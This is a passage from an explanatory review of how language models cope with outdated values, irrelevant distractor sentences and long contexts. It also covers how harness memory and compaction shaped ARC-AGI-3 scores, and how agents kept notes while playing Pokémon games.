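Some wrong answers were old values. When Hou and colleagues asked for a player's score after the second of three changes, 47 wrong answers gave the score after the first change and 19 gave the final score. Some models also changed scores that should have stayed the same. In one set of problems, the researchers asked about a player when the points went only to other players. The nine models they ran on their own machines gave 95 single-number answers, and 86 were wrong.

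In a separate set, where each update directly assigned a new colour, location or status, as in Wang and Sun's test, the models answered 90% of questions correctly after three to seven updates. So replacing a value a few times is fairly easy for models, while adding up the same number of changes without writing anything down is much harder. The two sets require different kinds of answers, so the gap between 90% and 31.7% is only a rough measure of how much difficulty the arithmetic adds.

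### Early answers that stay in a conversation

Outdated text in a context can also come from the model itself. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split the instructions for tasks such as writing code or solving a maths problem into pieces. Another language model played a user who revealed one piece per turn. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance averaged 39% lower than when the model got the full instructions at once.

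When all the pieces were put into a single message, models performed at about 95% of the original level, so splitting up the instructions did little harm by itself. In the longer conversations, models often guessed at missing details, proposed a complete answer too early, and then relied on it even when later messages contradicted the guess. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 had the same problem.

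This resembles proactive interference, because an early answer remains in the context and competes with newer information. But the model also has to judge when it knows enough to answer, which Wang and Sun's test does not require. People also get attached to their first ideas, and Laban and colleagues did not test how a human assistant would do in the same conversations. Laban and colleagues advise users to gather all the requirements and start a new conversation. Unlike an instruction to forget, this removes the old answers from the context.

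Old values and early guesses were correct or at least useful at some point, unlike information that was never relevant to the task. A model may still need them, for example if the user asks what changed. An agent that keeps notes has a similar problem with beliefs that were true in one task but are outdated in the next.

### Reasoning, bookkeeping and code

Wang and Sun compared four reasoning models with versions that answer directly. Reasoning helped only Nvidia's Nemotron Ultra, which was the weakest of the models when answering directly. DeepSeek-R1 did worse than DeepSeek V3 beyond 12 updates per key, and the other two did about as well as their counterparts. Wang and Sun could test the reasoning models only up to about 100 updates because their chains of thought became too long.

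These models are now old. The dataset's page lists GPT-5 and Grok 4 among the models that fail but gives no scores for them. Neither the page nor the paper covers reasoning models released in 2026. Hou and colleagues tested more recent models, but with their reasoning modes off. These studies therefore don't show how well the strongest current models would do.

Whether writing helps probably depends on what the model writes. Most models needed only a few written steps to add up seven changes to a score. But a model that copied out all 46 current values after each of 18,400 updates would produce hundreds of thousands of outdated entries, each of which could interfere with the next. It would do better to work backwards from the end and write down one value for each key, like the person with the printout. Numbering the updates might also help, for the same reason that signposts help models follow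 long lists of swaps. Wang and Sun numbered the updates in their paper's illustrations but not in the models' input.

Code removes almost all of the difficulty. A program of a few lines can read the stream and store each new value under its key, replacing the old one, and it is as accurate after 400 updates as after three. Models could not run code in either study, but in a harness that allows it, the model only needs to write the program and pass it the original text. The harness could also keep a table of current values and give the model only that table. The model would then have no outdated values to ignore, but it could no longer report earlier values unless the harness stored the history elsewhere.

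## Solving word problems that contain irrelevant sentences

Besides outdated values, a model's context often contains text that never mattered to the question, such as a search result about the wrong company or a detail the user mentioned in passing. Researchers often study how such text affects models by adding irrelevant statements to arithmetic problems. These additions should not change the answer.

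Many of these tests build on GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems. In 2023, Freda Shi and colleagues created GSM-IC by adding irrelevant sentences to such problems. *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* (Chatziveroglou, Yun and Kelleher, 2025) summarises their finding that one such sentence was enough to make models fail on problems they could otherwise solve, even with a chain of thought. GSM-NoOp, introduced in 2024, adds a clause that looks relevant but requires no operation, which lowered accuracy by up to 65%. Its creators concluded that models match surface patterns instead of reasoning.

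*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces GSM-DC, a test that measures how the harm grows with the amount of irrelevant text and where a solution goes wrong. Researchers can't learn either by adding a single irrelevant sentence to a problem and checking only the final answer.

### One problem with and without distractors

A program first draws a graph in which the points are quantities and the arrows show which quantities depend on which. One path through the graph leads to the answer. The program then adds quantities that are not on this path, turns everything into sentences and shuffles them. Here is one of the problems in simpler wording, without distractors:

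> The Arts Campus has 3 T&T supermarkets. The Science Park has 1 more Zion Market than the Arts Campus has T&T supermarkets. The Arts Campus has 4 times as many meat markets as the Science Park has Zion Markets. How many meat markets does the Arts Campus have?

The Science Park has 3 + 1 = 4 Zion Markets, so the Arts Campus has 4 × 4 = 16 meat markets. To keep numbers small, GSM-DC replaces every result with its remainder after division by 5, so the expected answer is 1.

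The version with distractors adds two sentences. One says that the Engineering Campus has 4 T&T supermarkets. The other says that the number of seafood supermarkets on the Arts Campus is the sum of its T&T supermarkets, its meat markets and the Science Park's Zion Markets. The answer is still 1, but a model that starts from the wrong campus would calculate 4 + 1 = 0 and then 0 × 4 = 0.

Yang and colleagues score each solution in three ways:

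- **Answer accuracy** requires only that the final number is correct.
- **Path accuracy** requires the solution to use every quantity on the path and no others, even if the arithmetic is wrong.
- **Step accuracy** requires the right path and correct arithmetic in every step.

A model that also works out the number of seafood supermarkets and then answers "1" gets credit only for the answer.

### Six models and up to fifteen distractors

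The researchers tested Grok-3-Beta, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o mini and three Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The problems had 2 to 5 steps and 1 to 15 distractors. Each condition had 100 problems. The prompt contained five solved examples and a description of how the quantities were related.

All six models did worse as the number of distractors rose. On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. Answer accuracy also fell but stayed higher than step accuracy. There are only five possible answers, though, so guessing would be right a fifth of the time.

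Some errors were not caused by distraction. In one example, GPT-4o mini followed the right path but calculated 3 − 4 as 0, when the remainder should have been 4. Grok-3-Beta failed 57% of the five-step problems even with one distractor, perhaps partly because the arithmetic was unfamiliar. The drop in scores as distractors were added is better evidence of distraction than the low scores are.

The required format also makes the test harder. A solution has to begin with the first quantity on the path, so the model must identify the quantities it will need before writing anything. A solution that includes an unneeded quantity is marked wrong, even though the extra line may do no harm.

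Yang and colleagues report that distractors do more damage on longer problems. They describe the error rate $E$ with $m$ distractors as

$$E(m)\propto m^{\delta}$$

where Grok-3-Beta's exponent $\delta$ rises from about 0.11 for two steps to 0.49 for five. The second exponent doesn't fit the step accuracy they report. It implies that the error rate almost quadruples between 1 and 15 distractors, but an increase from 57% to 81% is a factor of only 1.4.

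Distractors could still reduce accuracy more on longer problems, in part because a single mistake can make the final answer wrong. Suppose distractors lower the chance of getting each step right from 99% to 95%. Accuracy then falls by about 8 percentage points on two-step problems and 18 on five-step problems, even though the effect on each step is the same. But Chatziveroglou and colleagues, who added long unrelated documents to GSM8K problems, found that the loss hardly depended on the number of steps.

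### Training with distractors

To find out whether models can learn to ignore distractors, Yang and colleagues trained the smallest Llama model on 30,000 GSM-DC problems with up to 15 steps. They varied the number of distractors in the training problems and measured step accuracy on new problems of the same length:

| Distractors in training | Tested without distractors | Tested with distractors |
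|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 35.9% |
| Few | 67.3% | 64.8% |
| Many | 82.3% | 78.0% |

Training with many distractors reduced the gap from 46 points to about 4 without lowering accuracy on clean problems. This model has only a billion weights, so neither the transformer design nor small size seems to prevent a model from learning to ignore distractors of this kind. But the same program generated the distractors for training and testing, so the model may have learned what GSM-DC's distractors look like rather than how to judge relevance in general.

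The training also did little for longer problems. On problems with 16 to 22 steps, the same model scored 18.6% with distractors and 19.9% without, so something other than distractors must have caused most of its mistakes. Yang and colleagues raised the score with distractors to 24.2% by having a second model rate each partial solution and continuing only the highest-rated ones.

### Do reasoning models cope better?

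Yang and colleagues did not test any reasoning models. An early result by Chatziveroglou and colleagues looked promising. They filled up to 90% of the context window with web pages, financial statements and news articles, which lowered the number of correct answers by 62.5% for GPT-4o but only 3.57% for the reasoning model o1-preview. Each test had 56 questions, so 3.57% is two questions. The prompt described the documents as potentially useful context, which may be why GPT-4o tried to use them.

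*DAGGER* (2026) reports less encouraging results for smaller models on maths problems in Bengali. When the problems contained irrelevant sentences, the accuracy of ordinary models that wrote a chain of thought fell by up to 40.7 percentage points. Reasoning models lost 14.2 to 19.9 points and used about five times as many tokens.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models 60 graduate microeconomics problems. Each problem had a version with an added passage, typically 37 words long, that looked relevant but did not affect the answer. Every model answered every version five times. These passages lowered accuracy by 12.3 points on average, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with them.

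| Type of model | Number of models | Without the passage | With the passage | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons by default | 17 | 66.5% | 55.1% | 17% |
| Can reason, but not by default | 16 | 54.9% | 42.1% | 23% |
| No reasoning mode | 5 | 44.3% | 30.4% | 31% |

Akimitsu concludes that the ability to reason gives no protection against irrelevant sentences, because the drop in accuracy, measured in percentage points, did not differ detectably between reasoning and non-reasoning models. But the reasoning models started with more correct answers and lost a smaller share of them. The groups also consist of different models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning. That would require running the same models with reasoning on and off.

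The problems are not public, so it is difficult to check whether the added passages are irrelevant. In economics, a remark about taxes or competitors could reasonably change how someone reads a problem, and Akimitsu did not test whether economists would also be misled. Still, the results give little reason to think irrelevant text no longer misleads reasoning models.

### What irrelevant words do inside a model

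Each layer of a transformer performs attention several times in parallel, with separate queries, keys and values each time. Each of these operations is an attention head. Researchers can change or switch off individual heads to find out what they contribute.

*Lost in the Noise* (2026) measured where a small reasoning model attended while answering simple questions with misleading numbers added. The model attended much more to the distracting text when it answered wrong. This does not show that the attention caused the mistake, since a model that is already making a mistake might also attend to more of the text.

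Irrelevant words can affect an answer even without any confusion about their meaning. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, found that models give a token a higher probability after it has appeared in the context, which they call contextual entrainment. If $q$ is a question and $c$ is text placed before it, then for a token $t$ in that text,

$$P(t\mid c,q)>P(t\mid q)$$

Adding text to a prompt made the tokens in that text more likely as answers, on average, in all five models tested, even when the text was a single random word. For example, putting "Promotion" before a question about the colour of mangoes makes "Promotion" a more likely answer. The probability of these tokens often rose by a factor of 10 to 100, but it usually started between 0.001% and 0.1%, so a random word would still rarely become the model's answer. False statements had a stronger effect than true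 ones.

Niu and colleagues traced entrainment to between 3% and 10% of the models' attention heads. When they set the output of these heads to zero, entrainment became much weaker, and the models answered much as they would have without the added text. Models still need some entrainment in normal use, because they often have to repeat a name or number from the context.

Entrainment explains why a wrong token becomes more likely, but not why the model's support for the right one weakens. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, investigated this using a token's logit, the score that a model gives it before converting all scores into probabilities. They illustrate the effect with different sentences placed before "The capital of Germany is":

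| Text placed before the question | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Calculator. | −0.2 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

A fall of 2.3 in its logit makes "Berlin" about ten times less likely relative to any token whose logit stays the same. In this example, the longer sentence about computers does almost as much harm as the false claim about Munich.

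To find the heads responsible, Kukreja and colleagues gave each head $h$ a score:

$$s(h)=\text{average of}\;\; a_h\cdot\max\!\big(0,\;g_h^{\text{alone}}-g_h^{\text{added}}\big)$$

Here $a_h$ is the share of the head's attention that goes to the irrelevant text, and $g_h$ is the head's direct contribution to the right answer's logit, measured either with the question alone or with the irrelevant text added. A head scores highly if it attends to the irrelevant text and contributes less to the right answer when that text is present. The researchers call the highest-scoring heads intrusion heads.

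Each head's attention weights add up to one, so attention to the sentence about computers leaves less for the question. The measurements fit this explanation. The part of the heads' output that came from the irrelevant text raised the logits of words related to computers but hardly lowered the logit of "Berlin" directly. Most of the drop in that logit came from the rest of the output, where the words of the question contributed less.

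This suggested a way to repair the damage without removing the heads. Kukreja and colleagues stopped about ten heads per model, roughly 1% of the total, from attending to the context at the point where the model predicts its next token. The heads then attended to the question again. The researchers chose the heads using simple factual questions and tested the change on four other tasks, in four models with 7 to 8 billion weights each.

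On average, this recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to distractors, with similar results on GSM-DC and GSM-IC. If distractors had lowered a model's accuracy from 60% to 40%, recovering 57% of the loss would raise it to about 51%. Blocking twenty heads, including some that also help the model use relevant text, recovered only about 31%. The method also does not determine what is relevant, so someone has to specify which tokens count as context.

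Intrusion heads and entrainment heads seem to be mostly different heads. None of the twenty heads with the highest intrusion scores was in the entrainment group that Kukreja and colleagues used for comparison.

Irrelevant text in a word problem can also lead the model to choose the wrong calculation. In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) studied Llama-3.3-70B as it solved their re-creation of GSM-NoOp, whose original problems are not public. They found that the model mostly selects the operations in layers 22 to 36 of 80, before it fills in the numbers. The failures arose at this planning stage, where some attention heads that attended to the irrelevant clause promoted the wrong plan and others opposed it.

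Strengthening the heads that counteracted the wrong plan corrected about half of the failures. But when Qu and Gomes switched off either group, accuracy collapsed on problems the model could normally solve. Some of the heads involved in distraction are therefore also necessary for ordinary arithmetic.

### Long contexts without any distraction

Irrelevant sentences also make a text longer, and models can have trouble using information in a long text, depending on where it is. *Human-Like Lifelong Memory* (Lerma-Torres, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Nelson Liu and colleagues as showing that models use the beginning and end of a context well but often miss what is in the middle, an effect known as "lost in the middle".

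*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian et al., 2025) tested whether longer prompts make models less accurate even when they can find everything they need. Each prompt had the facts at the beginning, where models find them most easily, and the question at the end, with up to 30,000 tokens of filler in between. In a separate test, the models had to repeat the facts and the question word for word. With that much filler, Llama-3.1-8B did this perfectly for 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge questions, but its accuracy in answering them was 24.2% lower than without filler.

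The researchers first used essays as filler, but these could have distracted the model, so they replaced the essays with blank spaces. They then masked the filler so that the model could attend only to the facts and the question, which were still as far apart as before.

| Task and model | Accuracy without filler | Fall with 30,000 spaces | Fall with 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add three of 50 listed numbers, Llama | 97.0% | 48 points | 50 points |
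| GSM8K, Llama | 86.1% | 7 points | 19.6 points |
| GSM8K, Mistral 7B | 64.5% | 30 points | 15.1 points |

In one example, a model had to calculate x3 from x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46. With 25,000 spaces before the question, it wrote that x2 equals 100, then wrote that x2 was unknown and did not calculate x3.

With masking, the model can't attend to the filler, so the dilution of attention that Kukreja and colleagues describe can't explain the fall. Du and colleagues connect the fall to position biases that models acquire in training. Models don't normally encounter large masked gaps, which may also contribute and could explain why masking sometimes did more harm than spaces. Accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral when the facts and the question came together after 30,000 spaces, so the distance between them wasn't the only problem.

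Larger models were less sensitive to added spaces. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o's score on GSM8K fell 7 points, while Gemini 2.0's rose about 6. Both models still added the three numbers perfectly. The results therefore don't support the claim that a longer context makes every model worse.

Length alone also cannot explain the results on GSM-DC. Fifteen extra sentences add several hundred tokens, while 3,750 masked tokens lowered accuracy on GSM8K by only about two points. The content of the added sentences must matter much more than their length.

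A harness can avoid much of the harm from long contexts by having the model first copy out the relevant facts and then answer from a new prompt that contains only those facts and the question. On GSM8K problems padded with about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. On an established test with many documents, GPT-4o gained up to four points. The method depends on the model copying the right text, because any fact the model leaves out will be missing from the second prompt.

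### When unneeded text helps

The sentence about France made "Berlin" more likely by showing what kind of answer was wanted, even though it does not state the capital of Germany. In another example, from Niu and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B had to continue "In Argentina, people speak the language of", and its top suggestions included "love" and "football". When a sentence saying that the main language in Russia is Russian came first, the model favoured "Spanish". A filter that kept only sentences containing the answer would have removed this hint.

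Extra details can also be harmless. Chatziveroglou and colleagues gave GSM8K problems extra facts that fit the story but did not affect the answer. One such fact was that a woman who eats omelettes is a fitness enthusiast. GPT-4o and the largest Llama model solved as many problems as before, though several smaller models did worse.

In *DAGGER*, by contrast, the most harmful distractors were quantities belonging to people or things related to the subject of the question. A related sentence seems to help when it clarifies the question and to hurt when it adds another number that could go into the same calculation. The extra markets in GSM-DC are the harmful kind because their descriptions closely resemble those of the relevant markets.

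### People and irrelevant information

Distractors affect people too. In the flanker task, which Barbara and Charles Eriksen introduced in 1974, people have to identify a letter while ignoring the letters beside it. The neighbouring letters interfere even though people know exactly where to look. Yang and colleagues cite the task as evidence that people become slower and less accurate with more distractors.

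A word problem requires a different kind of selection, because the reader has to work out which sentences matter. There is some evidence that people also find this difficult. A 1999 study by Maria Chiara Passolunghi and colleagues found that children who were poor at solving word problems remembered less relevant information and more irrelevant information than good solvers did. People also tend to remember the beginning and end of a list best, which Lerma-Torres compares to how models use long contexts.

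Yang and colleagues did not test people on GSM-DC, so none of this shows whether people would do better than models. Someone reading the problem under time pressure might well start from the wrong campus. With enough time and the text in front of them, they could instead work backwards from the question. The number of meat markets depends on the number of Zion Markets, which depends on the number of T&T supermarkets at the Arts Campus. A person who follows this chain can skip the Engineering Campus and the seafood supermarkets, and more distractors would mainly add to the time they spend searching. A model could also write its solution in this order, but the examples in GSM-DC's prompts begin at the other end of the chain.

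## Working out an unfamiliar game

Unlike a word problem, which states every fact the solver needs, some tasks require the solver to act to find out what the task is, and then remember what it learned. ARC-AGI-3 tests this ability with games that come without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that develops tests for AI systems, released it in March 2026.

According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, depending on the game, and nothing changes until the player acts. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures, and each has at least six levels.

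In ls20, one of the 25 public games, the arrow keys move a small block through a maze. A symbol appears in the corner of the screen, and a similar symbol marks a door. At first the block can't enter the door. Moving the block onto a marker elsewhere in the maze rotates the symbol in the corner. Once the two symbols match, the block can enter the door and the level ends. Each move shortens a bar, and the player loses one of three lives when the bar runs out.

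Nobody tells the player any of this. Someone pressing keys at random has a 1 in 355 chance of completing the first level, but later levels add new rules to the old ones, so random play soon stops helping. A player who forgets what the marker does has to discover it again.

### How people play and how the score works

The foundation invited members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco and let them try each game once, for at most 30 minutes. The 486 participants made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of its ten players completed every level.

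The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each one. A typical person does much worse. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by their number of actions and uses roughly the middle one as the human baseline, for example the third of five. If that person needed $h$ actions and the model needed $a$, the model's score for the level is

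$$S=\min\!\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^{2}\right)$$

According to *VISTA* (2026), a model gets full credit on a level for matching the baseline number of actions, up to 115% for using fewer, and nothing if it doesn't finish. If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 14 scores 51% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and no game can contribute more than 100%. A total of 50% could therefore mean that a model finished every level with about 40% more actions than the baseline, or that it matched the baseline on some levels and never finished the rest.

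Only actions in the game count. A model can reason for as long as it likes between two moves without losing points.

### From under 1% to nearly 100%

At release, the best model scored 0.37%, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported. The baseline was then the second-best of ten players. In April the foundation switched to the more lenient baseline described above, which put Claude Opus 4.6 first with 0.50%. The main scores since then come from games that the foundation keeps private:

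| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March, rescored in April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) notes that the foundation only had time to test the model at its "High" reasoning setting, so 30.16% may not be the model's best possible score.

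Several models have since scored above 97%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% in October, and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% and GPT-6.2 at 100.00% in November. The list omits the harness each model used. Its score for Astra, 99.95%, matches the Provider Adapter result, so the other high scores may also depend on that kind of harness. Smaller models still do badly. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82%, although it solved 89% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, an older test with no interaction.

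### What each harness keeps

Both harnesses give the model the current frame as text and prompt it for an action. The model reasons privately, then writes a reply that ends with the action. The harnesses differ in what they do with all this text afterwards.

In the Standard harness, the model's whole reply goes into the context for the next turn, but its private reasoning does not, so the model can leave itself notes only in the reply. OpenAI found in July that the official harness discarded this reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and brief notes but not the thinking behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages when the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters.

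A frame has 4,096 cells. If each cell takes at least one character, 175,000 characters hold at most 42 frames. The sixth level of one public game, vc33, takes a person about 50 actions, so a model that needs as many could lose the level's first frames before finishing it.

**In the Provider Adapter harness**, the model company's software manages the context. For Astra, it keeps the private reasoning from one request to the next, in a form that the foundation can't read. When the conversation gets too long, it replaces the conversation with a summary, a process called compaction.

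| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| **Private reasoning** | Discarded after each action | Kept, then summarised |
| **Notes in the reply** | Kept | Kept, then summarised |
| **Old frames and moves** | Kept until the context is full, then dropped | Kept until the context is too long, then summarised |

The limit of 175,000 characters comes from OpenAI's July account of the harness. The foundation's later descriptions do not mention it, so the limit may have been different when Astra played.

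Neither harness changes the model's weights, so everything the model learns about the game has to be in its context. In the Standard harness, it has to decide what to write down before it knows what will matter. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows that Astra was good at this. In the game s5i5, which involves coloured arms that extend and rotate, it invented a compact notation for plans, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stand for colours. It also listed the coordinates of the button for each operation.

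A summary can still lose information, such as what the marker in ls20 does, and the model is then no better off than if the harness had dropped the original messages. But a good summary can also remove outdated positions and abandoned guesses that might otherwise interfere with the current ones.

### How much of the gap comes from context management

The 37-point gap between Astra's two best scores compares its highest reasoning setting in one harness with a lower setting in the other. The foundation also reports results at matching settings:

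| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 points |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 points |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 points |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 points |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |

The weights were the same in both columns, so apart from chance, the whole difference must come from the harness. Under the foundation's testing policy, each score comes from a single run, so the order of the Provider Adapter scores means little. But chance is unlikely to produce gaps of 36 to 80 points at all six settings. On the runs where both harnesses solved the game, the Provider Adapter also used 49% fewer tokens, as we would expect if the model no longer has to work out the game again on every turn.

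However, the results don't show which part of the harness helps. If kept reasoning is the main cause, the top row is puzzling, because there should be little private reasoning to keep when reasoning is set to "none". Compaction may matter more there, or the two harnesses may differ in some other way. Oddly, Astra also did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little. It may have done more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

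OpenAI's own experiment has the same gap. It ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games with both settings changed at once:

| | Oldest messages dropped | Conversation compacted |
|---|---|---|
| **Private reasoning discarded** | 13.3% | No score given |
| **Private reasoning kept** | No score given | 38.3% |

OpenAI writes that both changes helped, but the two missing scores would be needed to tell how much each contributed.

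Context management also can't explain the difference between models. With similar settings, Sol reached 38.3% and Astra nearly 100%, though on different sets of games. Even in the Standard harness, Astra's score was eight times Sol's. A harness with memory doesn't guarantee a good result either. The OpenClaw harness had memory and could run code, but it scored 5.2% on the public games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*.

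### What a controlled comparison would need

The simplest useful experiment would fill in the empty cells of the table, using the same model, games and instructions, with several runs per cell. The instructions matter because the official prompt at release contained little more than a statement that the model was playing a game and should try to win. The harness in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) adds an instruction to use as few actions as possible and an explanation that later levels usually build on earlier ones. This extra guidance may be the only reason a model scores higher with that harness.

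Harnesses can differ in many other ways. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) lists tools, planning and the number of model calls among the things a harness controls. Some designers also build in their own knowledge of the games. Before the release, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games and then tried them on the rest. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but in another game the model scored 0% with or without it.

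OpenAI trains its models to continue from their earlier reasoning, so a harness that discards it puts them in an unfamiliar situation. Part of their low score could come from this unfamiliarity and not from the missing information, a complication that identical conditions would not remove. Researchers could separate the two effects by training a model to play with its reasoning discarded, then measuring how much of the gap remains.

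Compared scores should also come from the same set of games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Sol's score is from the public games and Opus 5's is from private ones. The foundation describes the public games as easier than the private ones in its paper, but as harder in its testing policy, ARC Prize *Verified*.

### What the two scores are taken to mean

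OpenAI argues that the official harness made its models look worse than they are. It considers keeping reasoning and using compaction the realistic settings because it does both in ChatGPT and in its coding tool Codex.

The foundation uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to show what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. The Decoder reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of the foundation, responded to OpenAI's results by saying that general settings available to every customer are acceptable, but harnesses made for the test are not. He conceded that letting companies use different settings creates "a potential parity issue". The foundation calls Astra's results a major milestone but does not claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence.

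TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had played in the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% in that harness and Sol's 7.8%. But the headline goes too far, because Sol came nowhere near 99.9% in OpenAI's experiment even with retained reasoning and compaction. The 62.7% doesn't measure the model alone either, since the Standard harness also determines what the model can remember.

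Other doubts apply to both scores. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of language models, finds Astra impressive but questions how robust its abilities are, and expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. Developers may also have trained newer models on games similar to those in ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a private set of puzzle games on which Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than it did on ARC-AGI-3. On one game that combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor. These results are consistent with training on similar games but don't prove that it happened.

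### Which harness is fairer to people?

At its highest setting in the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Whether the comparison is fair depends on what people can use.

The Provider Adapter is closer than the Standard harness to how people remember what they learn during a game. A person who has just worked out that a marker rotates a symbol still knows it on the next move, and usually remembers why they went to the marker, without writing anything down. But the adapter also gives the model an exact record of many earlier screens, which people lack. The Standard harness seems closer in another respect, because the people in the foundation's tests had no scratch pad and could not run code.

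People see the game as a picture, while the model reads it as thousands of characters. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt the logic of five public games in short strings of text, because a model could fail the originals through difficulty with perception or spatial reasoning rather than with finding the rules.

A better comparison would look at how people and models find the rules. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) records 64 people thinking aloud during 144 successful attempts at the public games, with almost 137,000 actions. Researchers can compare the participants' guesses with the models' reasoning, where it is available. The data leaves out unsuccessful attempts, so researchers can't use it to learn how often people hold on to a wrong idea until they run out of time.

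### Wrong notes in Pokémon

Two projects in 2025 had already tried to replace a model's missing memory with notes and summaries. Both had a model play one of the first Pokémon games, which take people dozens of hours to finish and are far too long to fit in a context window.

Anthropic had Claude 3.7 Sonnet play *Pokémon Red*. The harness regularly summarised the conversation and let Claude keep a file of notes. According to Kyle Orland's *Why Anthropic's Claude still hasn't beaten Pokémon* (Ars Technica, 2025), Claude noted the wrong coordinates for the exit of a forest, relied on the note, and spent hours searching a small area around that point.

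Joel Zhang, an independent developer, had Gemini 2.5 Pro play *Pokémon Blue* with a harness that also summarised its progress. Gemini finished the game, but Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) documents similar errors. The player has to bring a thirsty guard a drink. In a later remake, the guard wants tea, which does not exist in the original. Gemini repeatedly concluded that it needed the tea and spent many hours looking for it. The report uses the term "context poisoning" for false information that gets into the goals and summaries and takes a long time to remove.

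The idea of the tea probably came from Gemini's training data, which would have included text about both versions of the game. A false belief like this can outlast the text that produced it, because each new summary may copy it from the last one. A person can also misremember a forest exit, but they would probably notice sooner that the search was failing.

One possible remedy is to record how certain each note is. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a harness for ARC-AGI-3 that rates every memory from 1, for an untested guess, to 5, for something the model has confirmed repeatedly. This helps only if the model rates its notes accurately and checks the uncertain ones. Later models have coped better with long games. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten *Pokémon FireRed* using only what is on the screen.

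### Long tasks with fixed weights

METR's measurements show that a model with fixed weights can work on long tasks despite these errors. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimated in May 2026 that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours of skilled human work. METR cautions that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the exact horizon is uncertain.

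By contrast, Ward and colleagues found a horizon of about three minutes for GPT-5.5 when it had to answer without writing out any reasoning first. The models and tasks were different, so the ratio of the two figures isn't meaningful, but written reasoning and tools plausibly account for most of the gap.

Files are particularly useful because they preserve a model's work. If a model spends an hour finding an error in a program and then fixes it, the corrected program stays on the disk even if the harness deletes the whole conversation, and the model can rerun the tests to see what works. Astra did something similar when it played ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that let it run code. In tu93, a maze with guards and patrols, it wrote one program to find its way and others for fighting and for predicting the patrols. Another program compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. This kind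 of check could have exposed the wrong forest exit.

The 16 hours are the time a person needs, and the model may take more or less. The model is also given the goal in METR's tasks but has to discover it in an ARC-AGI-3 game. A long horizon therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can work out an unfamiliar game, and success at either kind of task doesn't show whether the model will do better at the next one.

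## Learning across a series of related tasks

A new data engineer has to learn where everything is in a company's databases. They should answer a colleague's tenth question faster than the first, because they remember what they found while answering the earlier ones. Most tests of language models would not detect this kind of improvement, because the model starts each question from scratch.

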